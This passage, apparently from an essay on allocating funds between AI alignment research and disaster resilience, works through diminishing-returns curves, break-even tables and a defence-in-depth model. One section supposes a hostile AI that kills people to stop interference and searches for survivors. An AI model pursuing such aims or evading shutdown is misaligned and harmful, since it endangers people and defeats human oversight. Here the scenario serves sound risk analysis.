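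Resilience programs outside pandemic defence may have too few applicants for any of these methods. In that case, a funder could run a small call for proposals, perhaps $5 million, and ask each applicant what they would do with half the money and with twice as much. The answers would be optimistic, but they would show whether a second million dollars would pay for testing another food or for more staff on the same project.

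## Which side wins under each curve: a worked comparison

A funder that can't compare real applications from the two fields has to use rougher numbers: each field's spending, how steeply returns fall, and the equal-size advantage M. An M of 5 means that a dollar of alignment research would achieve five times as much as a dollar of resilience work if both fields were the same size.

### The break-even rule

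Suppose η is the same in both fields. Let A be spending on alignment research and R spending on resilience, either both annual or both cumulative. The marginal returns are

alignment research: M·c·A^(−η)

resilience: c·R^(−η)

Resilience should get the next dollar if its marginal return is higher, which is the case when

M < (A ÷ R)^η

The right-hand side is the break-even M. It depends only on the ratio between the fields, so it stays the same if both grow tenfold. The table gives the break-even M when alignment research receives $1 billion.

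| Steepness η | Resilience at $10 million | Resilience at $150 million | Resilience at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (square-root) | 10 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 | 6.7 | 1 |

These sizes are round numbers for illustration. The $1 billion and $150 million are loosely based on Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to AI safety and biosecurity, which both include other work. The $10 million is a generous estimate for food or electricity.

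A funder who believes that M is 5 should prefer a $10 million resilience field to alignment research under logarithmic or square-root returns, but should prefer alignment research under constant returns. If the resilience field is $150 million, the same funder should choose resilience under logarithmic returns and alignment research under square-root returns. Spending and quality are the same under both curves at $150 million, and only the exponent differs.

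The rule can also be solved for the steepness at which the fields tie:

η = ln M ÷ ln(A ÷ R)

With M at 5, the break-even η is 0.35 if resilience has $10 million and 0.85 if it has $150 million. Studies of other research suggested an η of 0.25 to 0.7 for a year's extra spending. Most of that range favours resilience if it has $10 million, but the whole range favours alignment research if resilience has $150 million. For cumulative spending, η could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so either side could win at the $150 million level.

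A wrong choice near the tie loses relatively little impact. In the $150 million case, a funder who picks alignment research when returns are logarithmic achieves 75% of what resilience would have, and one who picks resilience when returns are square-root achieves 52% of what alignment research would have. The same mistakes lose more against the $10 million field, where choosing alignment research under logarithmic returns would achieve only a twentieth as much as choosing resilience.

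### Resilient foods under three curves

We can run the comparison on published numbers from Denkenberger and colleagues' food model. In its survey version, the average dollar of a $100 million program is 20 times as valuable as a dollar spent on AI safety. If we hold that average fixed, the curve determines only how the benefit is divided between early and late dollars.

For any η other than 1, the average return between a starting total x₀ and a final total x₁ is

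average = c·(x₁^(1−η) − x₀^(1−η)) ÷ ((1 − η)·(x₁ − x₀))

Under square-root returns, with x in millions, the average return per dollar between $1 million and $100 million is 2c·(10 − 1) ÷ 99, or 0.18c. The return on the next dollar at $1 million is c, or 5.5 times the average. This multiple is about 21 under logarithmic returns and 1 under constant returns. In the expert version, with its $40 million program, the multiples are 3.7 under square-root returns, 11 under logarithmic returns and 1 under constant returns.

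The table shows how many times more a food dollar achieves than an AI safety dollar. The logarithmic row contains the published figures.

| Curve for food | Survey: next dollar | Survey: last dollar | Expert: next dollar | Expert: last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Square-root | 110 | 11 | 37 | 6 |
| Logarithmic | 400 | 6 | 100 | 4 |

Compared with logarithmic returns, a flatter curve implies that the next dollar does less good and the program's last dollar does more. Someone who favors the flatter curve should therefore be less excited about a first grant to resilient foods, but more willing to fund the whole program.

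Food stays ahead in every cell. Under constant returns, the next dollar achieves as much as the average dollar, so the modeled probability that it is better spent on food than on AI safety falls only from 98% to 92% in the survey version and from 99% to 97% in the expert version. The curve accounts for most of the headline ratio but little of this probability. The rest comes from the estimates of what $100 million for food and another $3 billion for AI safety would achieve, so critics of those estimates have a stronger case against the result than critics of the logarithmic curve.

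These recalculations do not change the AI safety estimate, which also contains a small correction for diminishing returns. That correction is a factor of 1.4, which falls to 1.2 under square-root returns and disappears under constant returns. Changing both sides consistently raises the survey version's 110 to about 130 under square-root returns and its 20 to about 29 under constant returns.

The starting point affects the result more than the exponent does. Suppose companies' own work on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria counts as $30 million of the $100 million, and the remaining $70 million has the same average return as before. The next dollar then achieves only 1.9 times that average under logarithmic returns and 1.4 times under square-root returns. The survey ratio becomes about 40 under logarithmic returns and 28 under square-root returns, compared with 20 under constant returns. Counting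 commercial spending therefore cuts the logarithmic ratio from 400 to about 40, and the choice of curve then changes the ratio by at most a factor of two.

The value of preparing for the loss of industry depends more heavily on the curve. On Sandberg's inputs, the last dollar of the $50 million program is worth about as much as a dollar spent on AI safety. If returns are logarithmic from $100,000, the average dollar is worth about 6 AI safety dollars and the next dollar about 500. With the average held at 6, the next dollar is worth about 70 under square-root returns and 6 under constant returns. Denkenberger and colleagues reported that reversing this result took four pessimistic inputs at once in the Sandberg version and seven in the other. The result is less secure than those counts suggest, because changing the exponent removes most of the advantage without changing any of those inputs.

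### Why M cannot be separated from its curve

A value of M from one model can't simply be used in another. Nobody has observed alignment research and resilience at equal size, so any M calculated from fields of different sizes depends on an assumption about how returns fall between those sizes.

In the survey version, the last food dollar, at $100 million, is worth 6 dollars of AI safety at $3 billion. The ratio of sizes is 30, so

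M = 30^η ÷ 6

This is 5 under logarithmic returns and 0.9 under square-root returns. On the first curve, AI safety is the better field at equal size, and on the second, food is slightly better. (Using the next food dollar instead gave an M of about 7, because the published ratios do not lie exactly on one logarithmic curve.)

The 6 was calculated with a logarithm. If we instead hold the average dollar's value at 20, the last dollar is worth 11 under square-root returns and 20 under constant returns. M is then 5 under logarithmic returns, 0.5 under square-root returns and 0.05 under constant returns. The same judgements about what the two programs would achieve can therefore give values of M that differ by a factor of 100, depending on the curve.

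A funder should therefore ask what comparison an estimate of M is based on. If an expert compared two $5 million projects in equally undeveloped fields, the funder can hold M fixed while varying the curve, as in the break-even table. If the expert compared what each field could do with more money today, the answer is already a comparison of marginal returns. Converting it to M and back adds no information, and it introduces an error if the two conversions use different exponents.

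### Different curves for the two fields

η need not be the same in both fields. Resilient food research may have a flatter curve than alignment research because the field is less developed, and buying equipment may have constant returns. On Jones's curve, returns to spending on AI risk reduction are almost constant at any amount now under discussion.

If the exponents differ, M changes with the size at which the fields are compared. Let S be that size, η_A the steepness for alignment research and η_R the steepness for resilience. Then

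break-even M = (A ÷ S)^η_A × (S ÷ R)^η_R

The table compares the fields at $100 million each, with alignment research again receiving $1 billion.

| Alignment research | Resilience | Break-even M, resilience at $10 million | Break-even M, resilience at $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| logarithmic | logarithmic | 100 | 6.7 |
| logarithmic | square-root | 32 | 8.2 |
| logarithmic | constant | 10 | 10 |
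| square-root | logarithmic | 32 | 2.1 |
| constant | logarithmic | 10 | 0.7 |

To beat the $10 million field, alignment research needs an advantage of at least 10 in every row. Against the $150 million field, the threshold ranges from 10 down to 0.7. In the last row, resilience should get the next dollar only if it is the better field at equal size, because its returns have fallen and those of alignment research haven't.

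The choice of S also determines which exponent matters. If S is $10 million, the current size of the smaller field, the second factor is 1 and only the curve for alignment research matters, so someone who can judge what alignment research achieved at that size doesn't need a curve for resilience. Past grants could inform that judgement, whereas any estimate of what resilient foods would achieve at $1 billion is speculation.

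### A limit on what alignment research can absorb

If alignment research had a hard limit on the money it could use each year, resilience would get every dollar beyond that limit at any M. But nobody knows exactly where the limit is. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues that a donor who is unsure of a hard limit should expect returns to decline smoothly, even if money beyond the limit is useless.

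For instance, a donor might think the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $600 million and $1.4 billion. At $800 million, the chance that alignment research can use another dollar this year is 75%. It falls to 50% at $1 billion and 25% at $1.2 billion.

Unused money also keeps some value. The Centre for Effective Altruism points out that an organisation can hold it in reserve, which reduces what other donors have to give next year, or spend it on staff who will let the organisation do more later. Let p be the chance that the field can use the dollar now and s the value of a saved dollar relative to a used one. Resilience then gets the next dollar when

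M × (p + (1 − p)·s) < (A ÷ R)^η

With p at 50% and resilience at $150 million, the thresholds become:

| Value of a saved dollar | Break-even M, square-root returns | Break-even M, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of a used one | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 11 |
| nothing | 5.2 | 13 |

If saving works well, the limit hardly affects the comparison. At an M of 5 under square-root returns, alignment research still wins unless saved money is nearly worthless. It might be if dangerous AI systems arrive soon, or if other donors later supply more than the field can use. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If those funders will fill the field to its limit anyway, a smaller donor's contribution will mostly displace theirs.

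An exponent estimated from how a year's grants get worse as the budget grows already includes some of the shortage of people, so a funder who adjusts for that shortage separately would count part of it twice. The shortage may also affect both fields, because Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers for biosecurity as well as AI safety. If the same few people investigate every grant, they should compare grants by benefit per hour of their time, which favours large purchases that are easy to check in either field.

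### How to split a large budget

A funder with enough money to move both fields can equalize their marginal returns, as Oehlsen recommends. The best split then follows from

M·A^(−η) = R^(−η), so A ÷ R = M^(1/η)

This is the break-even rule solved for spending. The table shows the share of combined spending that resilience should receive.

| Steepness η | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
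| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 15% |

The faster returns diminish, the more even the split, because the better field runs out of good opportunities sooner. If returns are constant, there is no reason to split the funding.

In the earlier example, M is 5, alignment research receives $1 billion, and resilience receives $150 million. Under the logarithmic rule, the ratio of alignment to resilience funding should be 5 to 1, so the next $50 million should go to resilience. After that, the funder should give five dollars to alignment research for every dollar to resilience. Under the square-root rule, the ratio should be 25 to 1, so the next $2.75 billion should go to alignment research. A donor with a few million dollars can't bring funding to either ratio and should give everything to the side that is underfunded under the chosen rule.

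The formula can also be used to infer M from a funder's spending. Coefficient Giving is spending about 4.5 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity. If it had equalized marginal returns, that ratio would imply an M of 4.5 under logarithmic returns or 2.1 under square-root returns. This is a weak guide to what its grantmakers believe, since a shortage of staff may have kept either program from reaching its best size, and both programs include other work.

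These splits are reliable only if the curve holds over the full range of spending. Cotton-Barratt claims logarithmic returns only "over a reasonable range", and a square-root curve for resilient foods shows why that limit is needed. On the survey version's figures, the next dollar for food starts at 110 times the value of a dollar for AI safety, and its value falls in inverse proportion to the square root of spending. With AI safety spending held at $3 billion, food would stay ahead until it had received about $12 billion. But the same curve implies that about $960 million would avert all of the harm from nuclear war, so it can't hold beyond that point. A funder can use it to compare the next few grants, but not to justify a budget in the billions.

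### Defence in depth

So far, the two fields have contributed separately to reducing risk. Some people argue for a more even split because prevention and resilience can be successive barriers against the same disaster. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three steps:

p = c × g × e

Prevention lowers c, the chance that a catastrophe occurs. Response lowers g, the chance that a catastrophe grows to a global scale once it occurs. Resilience lowers e, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The c here is a probability, not the constant in the returns curve.

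Halving c, g or e halves the risk p. The paper therefore advises funders to compare how many times they could halve each probability, rather than reductions in percentage points. If c is 10%, g is 100% and e is 50%, the risk is 5%. Cutting c from 10% to 5% or e from 50% to 25% would lower the risk to 2.5%, although the second cut is five times as large in percentage points.

The case for splitting the money depends on halvings becoming more expensive within each layer, because multiplication alone doesn't justify it. Suppose instead that every halving of c costs $1 billion and every halving of e costs $500 million. A $2 billion budget spent entirely on resilience buys four halvings and reduces the risk to a sixteenth, while an equal split buys three and reduces it to an eighth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their advice to spread money on diminishing returns, and add that it applies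 mainly to large budgets.

Denkenberger and colleagues make a stronger claim in a footnote, that it's usually most cost-effective to fund all three layers equally. The paper they cite recommends substantial funding for each layer, not equal funding. Equality requires a further condition, which *When causes multiply* states for any inputs whose effects multiply. Suppose c falls in proportion to A^(−a) as spending on prevention rises, and e falls in proportion to R^(−b) as spending on resilience rises. Then

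ln p = constant − a·ln A − b·ln R

and the best split is A ÷ R = a ÷ b. The exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage fall in each probability when its funding rises by 1%. Equal spending is best only if they are equal. If doubling prevention cuts c by 20% and doubling resilience cuts e by 5%, prevention should get about 4.4 times as much money.

The equation has the form of logarithmic returns with an M of a ÷ b, but the measure of benefit differs. Each doubling of a field's funding now removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. A commenter on *When causes multiply* objected that diminishing returns within each cause usually matter much more than the interaction between causes. The commenter pointed out that reducing existential risk from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement but would raise the value of other work that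 depends on survival by only about 1%.

The argument from layers is strongest within nuclear risk. Denkenberger and colleagues report that a single US agency was due to receive $2 billion in 2021 for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, while resilient foods had received less than $1 million in total, a ratio of more than 2,000 to 1. That split would be best only if a 1% increase in prevention funding lowered the chance of nuclear war by over 2,000 times the percentage by which a 1% increase in food funding lowered the chance that such a war destroys humanity's future. This is a good reason to move money to resilient foods from nuclear prevention, but not from alignment research.

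### If resilience does little against a hostile AI

Alignment research and resilience are layers of one defence only if resilience works against the disasters that alignment research is meant to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals as an agency risk, meaning that something deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an AI could anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Mushrooms and shortwave radios might keep people alive through a nuclear winter, but they would do little to protect people from an AI that was searching for survivors.

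If so, e is close to 100% for this risk and very hard to reduce. The paper's asteroid example covers this situation. A large impact would become a global catastrophe almost at once, so funders should put money into prevention and resilience rather than response. By the same reasoning, money for defence against a hostile AI should go to alignment research and to response, such as detecting and shutting down a dangerous system early. The paper does mention isolated underground refuges, staffed at all times, as a possible defence against deliberate killers, but it also cites an argument that new shelters would add little to the protection that isolated peoples and submarine crews already provide.

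Food and electricity programs may still deserve money because they protect against other disasters. But risks from separate disasters add rather than multiply, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say nothing about how to divide money between them. Combining their model with the power-law curves above gives an answer. Let p₁ be the remaining risk from hostile AI and p₂ the remaining risk from other disasters. Alignment research lowers p₁ with elasticity a, and resilience lowers p₁ with elasticity b₁ and p₂ with elasticity b₂. If both risks are small, the best split satisfies

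A ÷ R = a·p₁ ÷ (b₁·p₁ + b₂·p₂)

In an invented example, hostile AI poses a 5% risk and everything else poses a 1% risk. Doubling alignment research cuts the AI risk by about 10% (a = 0.15), and doubling resilience cuts the other risks by about 19% (b₂ = 0.3).

| Effect of resilience on the AI risk | Resilience's share of spending |
|---|---|
| none (b₁ = 0) | 29% |
| very small (b₁ = 0.01) | 32% |
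| as large as on other risks (b₁ = 0.3) | 71% |

Resilience receives a substantial share of the funding even if it is useless against AI. A funder who wrongly assumes it works equally well against every disaster would more than double that share. The first row's assumption is sounder for food and radios.

The layers multiply more plausibly when people use AI to cause an ordinary kind of disaster. If someone uses a model to help design a pathogen, the outcome depends both on whether the model refuses and on whether hospitals have respirators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes resilience as a further layer of defence, with examples that include screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested", so the elasticities for these programs are unknown. The report uses "resilience"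 more broadly than the three-layer model, which would count DNA screening as prevention because it stops an attacker from obtaining the material. A funder therefore has to decide which layer each program strengthens before applying the formula. For an AI-assisted pandemic, respirators are the clearest case of resilience.
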